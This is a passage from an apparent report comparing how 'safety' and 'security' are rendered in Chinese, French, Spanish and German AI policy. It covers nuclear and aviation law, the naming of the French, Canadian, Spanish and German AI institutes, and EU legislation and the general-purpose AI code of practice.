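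DigiChina is less concerned about the ambiguity. It considers the intended meaning "clearly" AI safety in the context of the international summits and the AI safety institutes, although the word has both meanings inside China. CSET also relies on context. Its translation of a draft Chinese AI law notes that *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security" and that the translator decided case by case, which works only if the surrounding text usually makes the meaning clear. The title of one Chinese standard contains *anquan* twice, and few readers of Chinese would object to CSET's translating it as "security" in "Cybersecurity Technology" and as "safety" in "Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services".

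This works well for compounds and for documents long enough to list their risks. Sheehan and Singer could analyse Framework 2.0 by going through nearly thirty named risks, without having to settle the meaning of one word. They also concluded that control of political content would remain the main concern of China's binding rules, so on this point they are closer to China Media Project than the dispute suggests.

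Short political statements are harder to translate. In 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee, called for what the newsletter *AI Safety in China #20* translates as "instituting oversight systems to ensure AI safety". The newsletter describes the line as vague. If "safety" were replaced with "security", the line would read like a plan against hackers or foreign enemies, and the phrase is too short to rule out that reading. DigiChina adds that Chinese policy thinking on AI anquan has its own history. CAICT published a framework for AI security in 2018, five years before the Bletchley summit, so officials who use the word today may not have the summit's meaning in mind.

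## France and Canada: sûreté, sécurité and two institutes

Chinese has one word for both safety and security. French has two, sûreté and sécurité, but they don't correspond to the English pair, and their meanings vary by industry. Sûreté means protection from accidents in a nuclear power station and protection from attackers in an airport.

The French names of France's and Canada's national AI institutes both use sécurité. In English, the French institute has "Security" in its name and the Canadian institute has "Safety".

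### Nuclear power

*Sûreté* and *sécurité* both originally described the state of someone who is in no danger, according to Energethique's *Sûreté et sécurité nucléaire*, a fact sheet on nuclear terms. The words later took on different senses through usage, and these vary with "cultures d'entreprise" (company cultures).

For nuclear power, the French parliament settled the senses by law. Article 1 of *Loi no 2006-686 du 13 juin 2006* (Journal officiel de la République française, 2006) makes sécurité nucléaire the wider term. It "comprend la sûreté nucléaire" (includes nuclear sûreté) and three other things:

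- protection against radiation;
- the prevention of malicious acts and the fight against them;
- civil protection after an accident.

Sûreté nucléaire consists of technical and organisational measures to prevent accidents or limit their effects ("en vue de prévenir les accidents ou d'en limiter les effets"). These measures cover the whole life of a plant, from design to dismantling, and the transport of radioactive substances. The definition is close to the narrow English sense of "safety", but sécurité nucléaire is much wider than the narrow English sense of "security", because protection from saboteurs is only one of its four parts.

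Sécurité has other meanings within this article. "Sécurité civile" is civil protection, the work of emergency services. The article also requires the state to inform the public about the effect of nuclear activities on "la santé et la sécurité des personnes", which in English would be people's "health and safety".

The regulator, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire, took its name from the narrower term, sûreté. It supervised sûreté and radiation protection, two of the four parts of sécurité. The government also had to consult it on draft decrees about sécurité nucléaire as a whole.

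In 2024 parliament merged the regulator with its technical support institute and loosened the definition of sûreté. Under *Loi n° 2024-450 du 21/05/24* (Journal officiel, 2024), the purpose of sûreté is now also, "more generally", to protect human health and the environment. In *Amendement no CD64*, the deputies Leseul, Battistel and colleagues proposed dropping the phrase "et plus généralement" because it suggested a general and vague objective, but the amendment lapsed. Read literally, the new phrase could cover deliberate damage, but malicious acts still come under sécurité.

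### Aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO, or OACI in French), a United Nations agency based in Montréal, sets the rules for protecting air travel against hijackers and bombers. *Annexe 17, Sûreté de l'aviation* (OACI, 2022) is the French text of these rules, which ICAO also adopted in English, Arabic, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. It defines sûreté as the "protection de l'aviation civile contre les actes d'intervention illicite" (protection of civil aviation against acts of unlawful interference). Examples of such acts include hijacking, taking hostages, smuggling a weapon on board and giving false information that endangers a flight.

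The same text uses sécurité for what attackers endanger. In French, ICAO defines unlawful interference as an act likely to compromise "la sécurité de l'aviation civile", and it requires each country to make the sécurité of passengers, crews, ground staff and the public its main aim. More generally, ICAO uses sécurité for a state in which the risks of operating aircraft are reduced to an acceptable level.

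European Union legislators follow the same usage. *Règlement (UE) 2018/1139* (Parlement européen et Conseil, 2018) set up the "Agence de l'Union européenne pour la sécurité aérienne" (European Union Aviation Safety Agency). In a later aviation text, the Conseil de l'Union européenne defines an "incident de sûreté" (security incident) as an event that compromises, or could compromise, "la sécurité des passagers" (the safety of passengers). French aviation officials therefore make the same distinction as English speakers, but use "sécurité" for safety and "sûreté" for security.

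The usage took time to settle. In 1974, ICAO adopted the first edition of the annex, with its rules against attackers, to carry out two resolutions of its assembly. The French title of one resolution refers to specifications and practices of "sécurité", and the other to the "sûreté" of air transport. People still mix up the words. The European Union's 2008 regulation on protecting aviation from attack has "sûreté" in its French title, but the European Parliament's summary of it is headed *Sécurité de l'aviation civile* (Parlement européen, 2008).

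Applied to four simple events, the French rules give these results:

| Event | French word | Narrow English word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A worn pipe breaks in a reactor | sûreté, and therefore also sécurité | safety |
| A saboteur breaks the same pipe | sécurité, but not sûreté | security |
| An engine fails in flight | sécurité | safety |
| A hijacker takes over the aircraft | sûreté | security |

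The nuclear and aviation industries only partly reverse the meanings of the two words. In both, sûreté is the specialised word for one set of measures, against accidents in a reactor and against attackers at an airport, while sécurité is also the more general word. French nuclear law includes sûreté within sécurité, and ICAO treats sûreté as a way of keeping people in sécurité. The French aviation regulator is likewise called the Direction de la sécurité de l'Aviation civile and contains a "Direction technique sûreté", which issued *Règles d'utilisation des modules de compétence* (Direction de la sécurité de l'Aviation civile, 2023), a set of rules on security training.

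### Which word for AI

French officials naming an AI institute in 2024 or 2025 had no legal definition to follow, because the nuclear and aviation definitions do not apply to AI. "Sûreté de l'IA" would probably make a nuclear engineer think of malfunctions and an airport manager think of attackers. "Sécurité de l'IA" is vaguer, so it better suits an institute that deals with both malfunctions and attackers.

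Sécurité was also already the usual word in the neighbouring fields of cybersecurity and national security. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, is the Agence nationale de la sécurité des systèmes d'information, and national security is sécurité nationale. Aviation is an exception. ICAO's French description of its 2016 changes to the annex uses "cybersûreté" for protection against computer attacks, where most French speakers would say "cybersécurité".

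French writers on AI who choose the noun *sécurité* may still use the adjective *sûr*, which is related to *sûreté*, because it is an ordinary French word for "safe". In the French announcement of its institute, the Canadian government uses the noun *sécurité* throughout but promises AI that is "sûre, responsable et digne de confiance" (safe, responsible and trustworthy).

### INESIA

On 31 January 2025 Clara Chappaz, the French secretary of state for AI and digital affairs, launched the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle, or INESIA. Two government bodies direct it together. The Secretariat-General for Defence and National Security (SGDSN) works under the prime minister, and the Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE) is part of the economy ministry. The institute has four members:

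| Member | Field |
| --- | --- |
| ANSSI | cybersecurity |
| Inria | research in computer science and digital technology |
| LNE | measurement and testing |
| PEReN | technical expertise for the regulation of digital services |

LNE has worked on measuring AI for more than 15 years and has done over 1,500 evaluations of systems that process language or images or control robots (LNE, 2025). PEReN is based in the economy ministry. Of the four, only ANSSI is mainly a security body. The other three measure, do research or help regulators, and that work fits the word "évaluation" in the institute's name at least as well as "sécurité".

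In *On the importance of a national AI strategy*, an interview with two of its specialists, Inria says that it had worked with the other three for more than a year before INESIA's launch, and that INESIA has no legal personality of its own. According to Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025), INESIA's mission is to bring together the main national bodies that already specialise in the subject.

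A year before the launch, the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne argued for a French AI authority in *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* (2024). France uses "autorité" for independent regulators, such as the one for nuclear sûreté. It launched an "institut" instead, which has no legal personality and is much weaker. Like its British and Japanese counterparts, the institute doesn't regulate, although one of its tasks is to support regulators.

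#### What INESIA does under "sécurité"

LNE lists three missions for INESIA: evaluating the reliability and performance of AI models, securing advanced models, and supporting regulation. AEGE's *Bulletin de veille cyber* (2025), a newsletter from a cybersecurity club, also lists three, but it replaces "securing advanced models" with analysing the risks connected with AI. Securing a model suggests protecting it from thieves and attackers, which is what the British government meant by "AI security" in 2023. The club's phrase is broader and could cover anything from a chatbot's wrong medical advice to help with making a weapon.

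LNE also describes the institute as dedicated to "national security in the AI domain" and to public trust, which adds a third meaning. The SGDSN's involvement supports that description, since it works on defence and national security.

The members' early joint work was about attacks on AI systems. A week after the launch, ANSSI presented *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk approach*, which describes the cyber risks to AI systems and recommends ways to deal with them. Inria, LNE and PEReN signed it, as did France's data protection regulator, the defence ministry's AI agency and 19 foreign partners. It is the clearest early example of work the four members could agree to do together, and its subject is information security in the ordinary sense.

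But French ministers presented INESIA mainly as a way to make people trust AI. Chappaz said it would help the government understand AI models "to build trust", according to the news site InDiplomacy. *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), a government document on AI policy by the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, mentions the institute in a passage on "taming" AI. The same passage covers help for teachers, the role of workers and trade unions, and "cafés IA", public meetings about AI around the country. The institute's stated purpose is "créer la confiance" (to create trust), with no mention of defence.

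The government also called INESIA a first in Europe. That holds at most for national institutes within the European Union, since Britain already had an institute and the Union already had its AI Office.

#### Why sécurité, and why "Security"

No French official seems to have explained in public why the institute's name includes sécurité. AEGE's newsletter traces the institute back to the Seoul Declaration, which governments adopted at the AI summit of May 2024. This explains the decision to have an institute but not the choice of word, and the newsletter is a weak source for the government's motives.

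The French institute launched two weeks before Peter Kyle announced the British change in Munich, so its name was not a response to that change. Its English name is also older than the British one. LNE published "National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security" on 10 February 2025, four days before Kyle's speech. Among the institutes discussed so far, the French one was therefore the first to have "security" in its English name. It is also the only foreign institute that the Chinese association's website could have been imitating when it referred to "AI security research institutions" early that month, although a translator's choice remains the more likely explanation.

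The institute's English name varies. Inria calls it the "National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI", which means the same. Campus France, which promotes French higher education abroad, describes it as an institute for "the assessment of the security of artificial intelligence". This changes the meaning, because the French name lists évaluation and sécurité as separate tasks. An institute that only assessed security would have no reason to test how well models perform, which is part of INESIA's first mission. All three versions use "security" rather than "safety".

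The English word could have come from the host, the SGDSN. Both the SGDSN and ANSSI have "Security" in their English names, so officials there would naturally write "security" for sécurité. Or translators may simply have chosen the English word that looks most like the French one. LNE's text is some evidence for this. It uses "AI Safety Institutes" for the foreign bodies in the same paragraph that announces that France, with its institute for "Security", has joined them. The writer evidently saw no great difference between the two words.

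These explanations are hard to separate with French evidence alone, because either the host or the resemblance between the words could explain "security". Canada is a better test, since its institute belongs to a ministry for industry and its French name is official, not a translation made by foreigners.

#### The Cour des comptes on French AI policy

In November 2025 the Cour des comptes (2025), France's national audit office, reviewed the government's AI strategy. It found that the state had planned to spend 1.1 billion euros between 2023 and 2025, a third less than it had first announced. Most programmes started slowly, and by 30 June 2025 the state had used only 35% of the money. The auditors also judged that the management of AI policy had "remained complex", despite some improvements and several successes in coordinating with other national strategies.

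This criticism concerns AI policy as a whole. It applies rather well to INESIA, which has two supervisors, four members and no legal status of its own, but INESIA is also meant to coordinate bodies that previously made separate agreements with each other. Whether it has made matters simpler depends on what the four members now do together that they didn't do before.

The table of contents of the Cour's full report, hosted on the government's information site Vie publique, also uses sécurité. The auditors found less clear progress in "défense et sécurité" than in the main priority of the strategy's first phase. Next to "défense", the word means national security, which is far from its meaning for workplaces or airline passengers.

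### Canada's two official names

The Canadian government announced its institute in Montréal on 12 November 2024, about a week before the international network's first meeting. The English announcement, Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), abbreviates the name to CAISI. The French version, from Innovation, Sciences et Développement économique Canada (2024), the industry ministry that houses the institute, calls it the "Institut canadien de la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle", or ICSIA.

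The institute started with 50 million Canadian dollars over five years and has two research programmes. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, funds projects that researchers propose. The National Research Council runs projects for the government, some on priorities such as cybersecurity and others with institutes abroad. The risks the government mentioned at the launch were the misuse of AI for disinformation, cybersecurity breaches and election interference. All of these are deliberate, so they are security problems by the intent test, but the institute's English name uses the word "Safety".

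Because the government published the announcement in both languages, it is possible to compare the wording phrase by phrase.

| English version | French version |
| --- | --- |
| Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Institut canadien de la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | réseau international des instituts de la sécurité de l'IA |
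| AI safety research | recherche en sécurité de l'IA |
| safe development and deployment | développement et déploiement sécuritaires |
| safe and responsible development | développement sûr et responsable |
| robust safety guarantees | garanties sécuritaires efficaces |
| cybersecurity | cybersécurité |

In the French version, the noun "safety" becomes sécurité wherever it is translated with a noun, and sûreté never appears. Sécurité is also used in "cybersécurité", so the same word covers the safety of AI and the protection of computers. The adjective "safe" is translated as either sûr or sécuritaire, apparently with no difference in meaning. Canadians use sécuritaire in this sense, but in France it usually describes law-and-order politics, so "garanties sécuritaires" would sound odd there.

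One passage in the English version of the press release appears to be translated from French. It quotes François-Philippe Champagne, then the industry minister, as saying that the "Canadian Institute for Artificial Intelligence Security" will propel Canada to the forefront of efforts to use AI responsibly. That is not the institute's official English name, and the title of the press release uses "Safety". The French quotation has the correct French name, and its sentences run parallel to the English ones, so somebody most likely translated it into English and chose "Security" for sécurité. The press release came out three months before the British government chose "Security" for its own institute.

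A translator working for a Canadian industry ministry, with no connection to defence or intelligence, mistakenly translated sécurité as "security" when the text did not make the official name obvious. French officials could have done the same, so "security" in INESIA's English name doesn't prove that the SGDSN wanted it there. The word is still suitable, given the SGDSN's role and LNE's reference to national security.

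CIFAR's French announcement (Brooks, 2024) uses sécurité for "safety", as the ministry does. The institute's research programme was to take its first priorities from the international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Brooks notes that the report is in English, so she had to translate "safety" when she described it in French as a report on "la sécurité de l'IA avancée".

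The Canadian and French governments both used sécurité in the French names of their institutes, although an industry ministry hosts the Canadian one and a secretariat for national security hosts the French one. If the host had determined the word, one would expect the names to differ, especially since French also has sûreté. Sécurité appears to be the default French word for this subject. The host can at most have influenced the English names, and even that is uncertain for Canada, whose English name copies those of the British and American institutes of the time.

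### Canada after the renamings

Canada kept both names after the British and American changes of 2025. In September 2025, officials prepared Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025) for Evan Solomon, the minister of AI, in case members of parliament asked about the institute. Its title uses the unchanged English name, and the suggested answer begins with the importance of safety for public trust. The question asks why the government created the "Canadian Artificial Safety Institute", presumably omitting "Intelligence" by mistake.

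In July 2026, the month of the institute's agreement with South Korea, its web page on the Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada site also still used "Safety" in its title, *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. Its contact address combines the two abbreviations, CAISI and ICSIA. The page links to the mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, under the network's original name, and to a memorandum with Australia on "artificial intelligence safety collaboration".

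It would have been unusually easy for Canada to follow Britain in changing "Safety" to "Security". The English abbreviation CAISI would have stayed the same, as AISI did in Britain, and so would the French name, since sécurité covers both words. Only one word of the English name would have changed. The government kept "Safety", which suggests that it was content with the word, or at least saw no advantage in changing it.

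Canada even had a small reason to want a new abbreviation, because the American centre was also called CAISI from June 2025 until it changed its name for the second time in the autumn of 2026.

### From a "safety" partnership to a "security" partnership

Britain and Canada announced the UK-Canada Science of AI Safety Partnership in May 2024, six months before the Canadian institute existed. They renewed it under another name on 13 October 2026. The British Cabinet Office's announcement, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), describes three kinds of work.

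- On standards, the two countries will develop standards that work together, so that many organisations can adopt suitable "AI security practices", and choose areas for common international standards.
- On information, they will share more about AI security challenges, with sensitive reports going through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. They will also exchange lessons on making their societies more resilient.
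- On technical cooperation, they will hold regular exchanges on frontier AI capabilities, new risks and evaluation methods, and explore exchanging staff and coordinating their evaluations.

The technical cooperation would fit equally well under "Science of AI Safety", because it consists of learning what models can do and how to test them. The use of intelligence channels is more clearly a matter of national security. So the new word partly describes what the two governments now do together and partly reflects the vocabulary Britain had already adopted for its own institute.

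However, British officials did not always use "security". The announcement commits the two countries to cooperation between "the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute". It also says that Solomon had met like-minded ministers on 18 September to strengthen international cooperation on "AI safety". The word "safety" mostly appears where the subject is Canadian. In April 2026, by contrast, Liz Kendall had applied the British term to other countries' institutes, including Canada's.

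The announcement uses "security" to cover a wide range of harms. One recent step it lists towards "global AI security" is the Canadian prime minister Mark Carney's signing of a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September. Judging by its title, the call is about keeping control of AI, and most engineers would consider unintended loss of control a safety problem. Kyle had already included loss of control under "security" when he renamed the British institute. The list also includes a joint warning from June 2026 about AI and cyberattacks, which is a security matter by any definition.

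Most of the change in the partnership's title would be lost in French. The Canadian ministry translates "AI safety" as "sécurité de l'IA", and a translator could hardly use anything else for "AI security". Changing to "sûreté" would make the new title look like a break with the institute's own French name, and would make readers think of nuclear accidents or airport checks, depending on where they work. A French-speaking Canadian comparing the two titles would therefore probably notice that "science" had gone, but could not tell that "safety" had become "security".

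## Spain and the European Union: seguridad, and one text in many languages

Spanish translators have only *seguridad* for both "safety" and "security", whereas French translators can use *sûreté* and *sécurité*, though readers may disagree about which is which. *Seguridad* covers protection from accidents and attacks, policing, and even legal certainty. Spanish speakers narrow it with an adjective or a prefix, much as Chinese speakers narrow *anquan*.

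| Spanish | Literal meaning | Usual English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| seguridad tecnológica | technological seguridad | safety, in nuclear texts |
| seguridad física | physical seguridad | security, in nuclear texts |
| seguridad informática, ciberseguridad | computer seguridad, cyber-seguridad | computer security, cybersecurity |
| seguridad aérea | air seguridad | aviation safety |
| seguridad jurídica | legal seguridad | legal certainty |

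### The atomic agency's two adjectives

The first two terms come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes international standards for nuclear power. In a preface to the IAEA's *Glosario de seguridad nuclear tecnológica y física del OIEA* (2022), its Spanish translators call the ambiguity of seguridad "en cierto modo irreductible" (to some extent irreducible). Their usual solution is to add an adjective where the context requires one:

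- Seguridad tecnológica means keeping a plant in proper operating condition, preventing accidents and limiting their consequences.
- Seguridad física means preventing, detecting and responding to crimes and other deliberate unauthorised acts. The acts may involve nuclear or radioactive material, or target the material or the facilities that hold it.

The adjective física is misleading if a reader takes it literally. The IAEA translates "information security", which means keeping information confidential, intact and available, as seguridad física de la información, and treats computer security as a branch of it. Seguridad física therefore includes protecting a plant's network from remote attacks. The adjective probably goes back to the agency's first guidance on the subject, from 1975, which covered the physical protection of nuclear material. Since 2002 the agency has extended the field to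 computer security and other subjects, but it has kept the adjective.

The two terms also overlap, and the IAEA admits in its entries for both that there is no precise distinction between them. *Seguridad física* is about deliberate human acts, while *seguridad tecnológica* is about harm from radiation, whatever the cause. Sabotaging a reactor pipe therefore falls under both, unlike in French nuclear law. Ordinary words can also change meaning between the two fields. For safety staff, *respuesta* (response) usually means dealing with an emergency, but for security staff it also includes collecting evidence and investigating the incident.

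The translators left the adjectives out of most of the glossary, so readers have to work out the sense from the context. They explain that English speakers sometimes use "safety" for the whole of nuclear safety, including protection from attackers, so adding tecnológica every time would have narrowed the meaning. As a compromise, they put the adjectives in brackets in the entry for "safety", which reads "seguridad (tecnológica) (nuclear)".

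The IAEA included the adjective *tecnológica* in the title of its *Glosario de seguridad tecnológica del OIEA* (2007) but dropped it from the *Glosario de Seguridad del OIEA* (2018), presumably because nothing else in the later title could be confused with safety. The 2022 edition added the vocabulary of security. TermCoord's *IAEA Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary* (2022), a notice from the European Parliament's terminology unit, gives the English title with both words, and the Spanish title needed both adjectives to match.

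Spanish needs the adjectives when a sentence contrasts safety with security, because *seguridad* alone can mean either. The IAEA's *La seguridad informática en el mundo nuclear* (2023), an article on computer security, advises plants to improve both without compromising either. It adds that security measures usually protect the equipment that keeps a plant safe.

This solution would not work well for AI. Outside the nuclear industry, many readers would probably take seguridad tecnológica to mean protecting technology from hackers, which is close to the opposite of what the IAEA means. Seguridad física de la IA would suggest guards at a data centre. Even without an adjective, the phrase can mean protecting AI from attack, as "seguridad de la inteligencia artificial" does in a 2022 report on the building-technology site CASADOMO. The report covers a study by ETSI, a European telecommunications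 standards body, of what computer hardware contributes to that protection. In English this would be "AI security", in the sense the British government gave the term in 2023.

### An agency for supervision

Spain's national AI body is the Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial (Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence), or AESIA. The S stands for supervisión, not seguridad.

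The agency's name is older than any of the AI safety institutes. According to BOE's *Real Decreto 729/2023* (2023), the agency's statute as printed in Spain's official gazette, the state budget law of 28 December 2021 authorised the government to prepare a law creating the agency and gave its full name. A law on start-up companies provided for the agency a year later, and the government approved the statute on 22 August 2023. Britain launched its institute that November, so Spain had no foreign institute's name to copy or reject when it chose the name.

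"Supervision" also describes the agency's powers. AESIA has its own legal personality, assets and autonomy, and it has *potestad administrativa*, the authority to make official decisions that bind others. These powers make it a much stronger body than France's INESIA, and they mean it does not fit Araujo and colleagues' description of an AI safety institute.

Some of AESIA's tasks resemble those of the institutes. In a June 2024 presentation, AESIA (2024) said it planned to evaluate ALIA, a Spanish language model, and draw lessons in good practice from it. AESIA also planned to create a sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies can try out new systems, and to take part in European discussions on how to apply the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It described the goal as "IA confiable y ética" (trustworthy and ethical AI).

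In February 2025, the month Britain renamed its institute, the agency's staff, who had been working from home, moved into temporary offices in A Coruña, in north-western Spain, according to the news site ESMARTCITY (2025). The agency kept its name after the English renamings. Its *Resolución de 25 de agosto de 2025* (BOE, 2025), on delegating powers within the agency, uses the full name from 2021.

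Seguridad does appear in the agency's own documents. In an account of its legal basis, AESIA calls the 2023 statute an important step towards seguridad jurídica, by which it means that people and companies know what the law requires of them. AESIA's *Guía práctica y ejemplos para entender el Reglamento de IA*, a guide to the AI Act, explains "componente de seguridad" (safety component) and other terms with examples.

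Spain did not join the international network under its own name, but the European Commission belonged to it on behalf of the EU. None of the ten founding members was a Spanish-speaking country.

### The British renaming in Spanish

The literal Spanish translation of both "AI Safety Institute" and "AI Security Institute" is Instituto de Seguridad de la IA. A journalist who translated both names this way in February 2025 would have given the institute the same Spanish name before and after its change of name.

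A journalist writing in Spanish can leave both names in English, but this helps only readers who know the difference between "safety" and "security". The journalist could also use the IAEA's adjectives, but "Instituto de Seguridad Física de la IA" would suggest that the institute deals with locks and cameras. It is easier to describe the content of the change, because Peter Kyle's list of subjects is as clear in Spanish as in English.

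The IAEA's definition of seguridad física is still a good description of what the British were doing. It covers deliberate acts that involve nuclear material, such as building a bomb, and acts directed against the material, such as theft, so it combines the British government's 2023 and 2025 senses of "security".

### The same law in several languages

Institute names are hard to compare across countries because each government had its own reasons for its choice. European Union law allows a more controlled comparison. A regulation has the same legal force in all 24 official languages, so its versions have the same legislators, subject and intended meaning and differ only in language. The entry for the *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), a regulation on the cybersecurity of products with digital parts, lists all 24 versions.

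The table compares wording from the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act and two aviation laws that the AI Act cites.

| English | Other versions | Gloss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| health, safety | Spanish: la salud, la seguridad | health, safety or security |
| | German: Gesundheit, Sicherheit | health, safety or security |
| safety component | Spanish: componente de seguridad | component for safety or security |
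| | German: Sicherheitsbauteil | part for safety or security |
| civil aviation security | Spanish: seguridad de la aviación civil | safety or security of civil aviation |
| | French: sûreté de l'aviation civile | protection of civil aviation from attackers |
| Aviation Safety Agency | Spanish: Agencia para la Seguridad Aérea | agency for air safety or security |
| | French: Agence pour la sécurité aérienne | agency for air safety |
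| cybersecurity | Spanish: ciberseguridad | cyber-safety or cyber-security |
| | German: Cybersicherheit | cyber-safety or cyber-security |
| | French: cybersécurité | cybersecurity |
| | Romanian: securitate cibernetică | cybernetic security |

The Spanish translators used "seguridad" for both safety and security every time, and the German translators did the same with "Sicherheit". Neither added an adjective. The French translators used their second word, "sûreté", for protecting aircraft from attackers.

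For "safety component" the repetition does little harm, because the legislators defined the term. The German definition, which the media regulator Medienanstalt RLP (2025) reproduces in its copy of Article 3, covers parts that perform a *Sicherheitsfunktion* for a product or an AI system, and parts whose failure or malfunction endangers the health and *Sicherheit* of people, or property. The second kind is plainly about accidents. *Sicherheitsfunktion* could also refer to protection from intruders, but the rest of the law makes this less likely. The Spanish text lists the products that contain such components, including machines, toys, lifts, gas appliances and medical devices, which will make readers think of injuries rather than intruders.

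Even the English term is not limited to accidents. Recital 49, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, mentions AI systems that are safety components of products or systems covered by certain older laws, or are such products themselves. The first law listed is the 2008 regulation on protecting civil aviation from attack.

The exemption in recital 44 is a harder case. The AI Act bans systems that detect people's emotions at work and in education, but in English it exempts systems used strictly for "medical or safety reasons". The Spanish text has "fines médicos o de seguridad". Suppose an employer wants cameras to pick out angry visitors who might attack the staff. Under the English text, the employer would have to argue that this is a matter of safety, though "security" would be the more natural word. The Spanish word seguridad covers both, so the employer would not need that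 argument. The word "strictly" and the recital's only example, therapy, both favour a narrow reading, and European courts compare the language versions when they seem to diverge. The exemption therefore probably means the same in both languages, but a Spanish reader would need the English version or legal advice to be sure.

The Spanish text cites the aviation laws in footnotes on neighbouring pages. One, on the seguridad of civil aviation, covers hijackers and bombers. The other set up an agency for Seguridad Aérea, which deals with accidents. A Spanish lawyer has to know the laws to tell which is which. The Spanish text also uses seguridad in the name of the EU's Area of Freedom, Security and Justice, which covers borders, police and courts.

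"Cybersecurity" is easy to translate. The prefix rules out most accidents that do not involve computers, so each language adds its equivalent of "cyber" to its usual word for security. The Council of the EU's *Règlement sur la cyberrésilience* (2024) uses *cybersécurité*, the Romanian version, *Regulamentul privind reziliența cibernetică* (2024), uses *securitate cibernetică*, and the German version uses *Cybersicherheit*. A law about both computer faults and computer attacks would still need further words. The IAEA prefers *seguridad informática* to *ciberseguridad* but treats them as synonyms.

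The renamings of 2025 did not affect how the Spanish text states the AI Act's purpose. The version adopted in 2024, from the Conseil de l'Union européenne, calls for a high level of protection for "la salud, la seguridad y los derechos fundamentales" (health, safety and fundamental rights). The Spanish text of the European Union's *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, uses the same three terms. The German version of Article 1, in Universität Potsdam's *Die Bestimmungen der KI-VO (EU) 2024/1689 und die jeweils zugehörigen Erwägungsgründe* (2025), likewise puts *Sicherheit* next to health, where it means safety.

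The language versions are not independent of each other, which limits this comparison. The cover page of the Romanian text is marked "(OR. en)", meaning that the original is in English. Translators start from a draft that already uses either "safety" or "security", and they must also stay consistent with older laws. The Spanish and German texts therefore show how well one word can convey an English distinction, but not whether legislators drafting in Spanish or German would have made the same distinction, or made one at all.

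Most passages in these laws also contain only one of the two English words. A translator who sees "safety component" has no reason to distinguish safety from security, because the phrase doesn't contrast them. A title that contains both words is a better test.

### A chapter called "Safety and Security"

The 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many different tasks, has a chapter called Safety and Security. Independent experts wrote the voluntary code to help companies show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it was published on 10 July 2025 and has two other chapters, Transparency and Copyright. The Safety and Security chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Companies can sign it separately, and Elon Musk's company xAI signed only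 that chapter.

The code uses "safety" and "security" for different things. In the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, an online guide to the code, Commitment 5 covers "safety mitigations", measures throughout a model's life that keep its risks acceptable. Commitment 6 covers "security mitigations", which protect the model and the buildings and machines it depends on from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. This is close to the British definitions of 2023. Misuse such as getting a model's help with a weapon would most likely fall under safety.

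One exemption shows the difference between safety and security. A company does not have to meet Commitment 6 for a model if anyone can already download the parameters (the numbers that make a model work) of a more capable one, because thieves would gain little by stealing the weaker model. The duty also ends once the company publishes the model's parameters or securely deletes them. The commitment on safety mitigations has no such exemption, since a model that anyone can download can still do harm.

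The code is not an EU law, however, so the 24-language rule does not apply to it. The Future of Life Institute notes that the official text exists only in English and that the translations on its own site are AI-generated. The code's title therefore has no official Spanish, German or French version, and translators have to choose their own wording.

The Basque government's Spanish summary, Euskadi.eus' *Código de buenas prácticas de inteligencia artificial de uso general* (2025), calls the chapter "Seguridad y Protección". The translator avoided repeating seguridad by using a second word, protección (protection). Judging by the word order, seguridad stands for safety and protección for security.

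The result reads well, but the meaning has changed a little. With protección, it's unclear who or what needs protecting, or from whom. Spanish readers also know the word from data protection and consumer protection, and may expect a chapter on users' rights instead of one on stolen models. Seguridad still includes security, so it already covers much of what protección was meant to add. A few lines earlier, the same summary uses seguridad jurídica for legal certainty.

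"Seguridad y ciberseguridad" would be closer to the contents, because Commitment 6 is mainly about cybersecurity, but it would leave out the protection of buildings and equipment. A French translator could write "sûreté et sécurité", but the nuclear and aviation fields use those two words differently.

Official translators also vary their words where no such difficulty exists. On the European Commission's Spanish page *Código de buenas prácticas de la IA de finalidad general*, written while experts were still drafting the code, "general-purpose" appears within a few lines as finalidad general, propósito general and uso general. The Spanish title, like the French one the Commission used in a letter to the French Senate, adds "good", so a "code of practice" becomes a code of good practices. Some of the Commission's Spanish pages are machine-translated, including one about guidance for advanced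 AI systems, where the Commission says its eTranslation service produced the text.

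## Germany: one word and an institute for both meanings

Like the Spanish seguridad, the German word Sicherheit covers protection from both accidents and attackers, and it can also mean certainty. When the German government set up an AI institute in 2026, it still used both English words in the name AISI Deutschland, where SI stands for "Security and Safety Institute". It made one federal agency responsible for security and another for safety.

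### How German speakers narrow Sicherheit

German speakers mostly narrow the word by building compounds or adding an adjective.

| German | Literal meaning | Usual English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Informationssicherheit, IT-Sicherheit | Sicherheit of information, of IT | information security |
| nationale Sicherheit | national Sicherheit | national security |
| funktionale Sicherheit | functional Sicherheit | functional safety |
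| Verkehrssicherheit | Sicherheit in traffic | road safety |
| KI-Sicherheit | Sicherheit of AI | AI safety or AI security |

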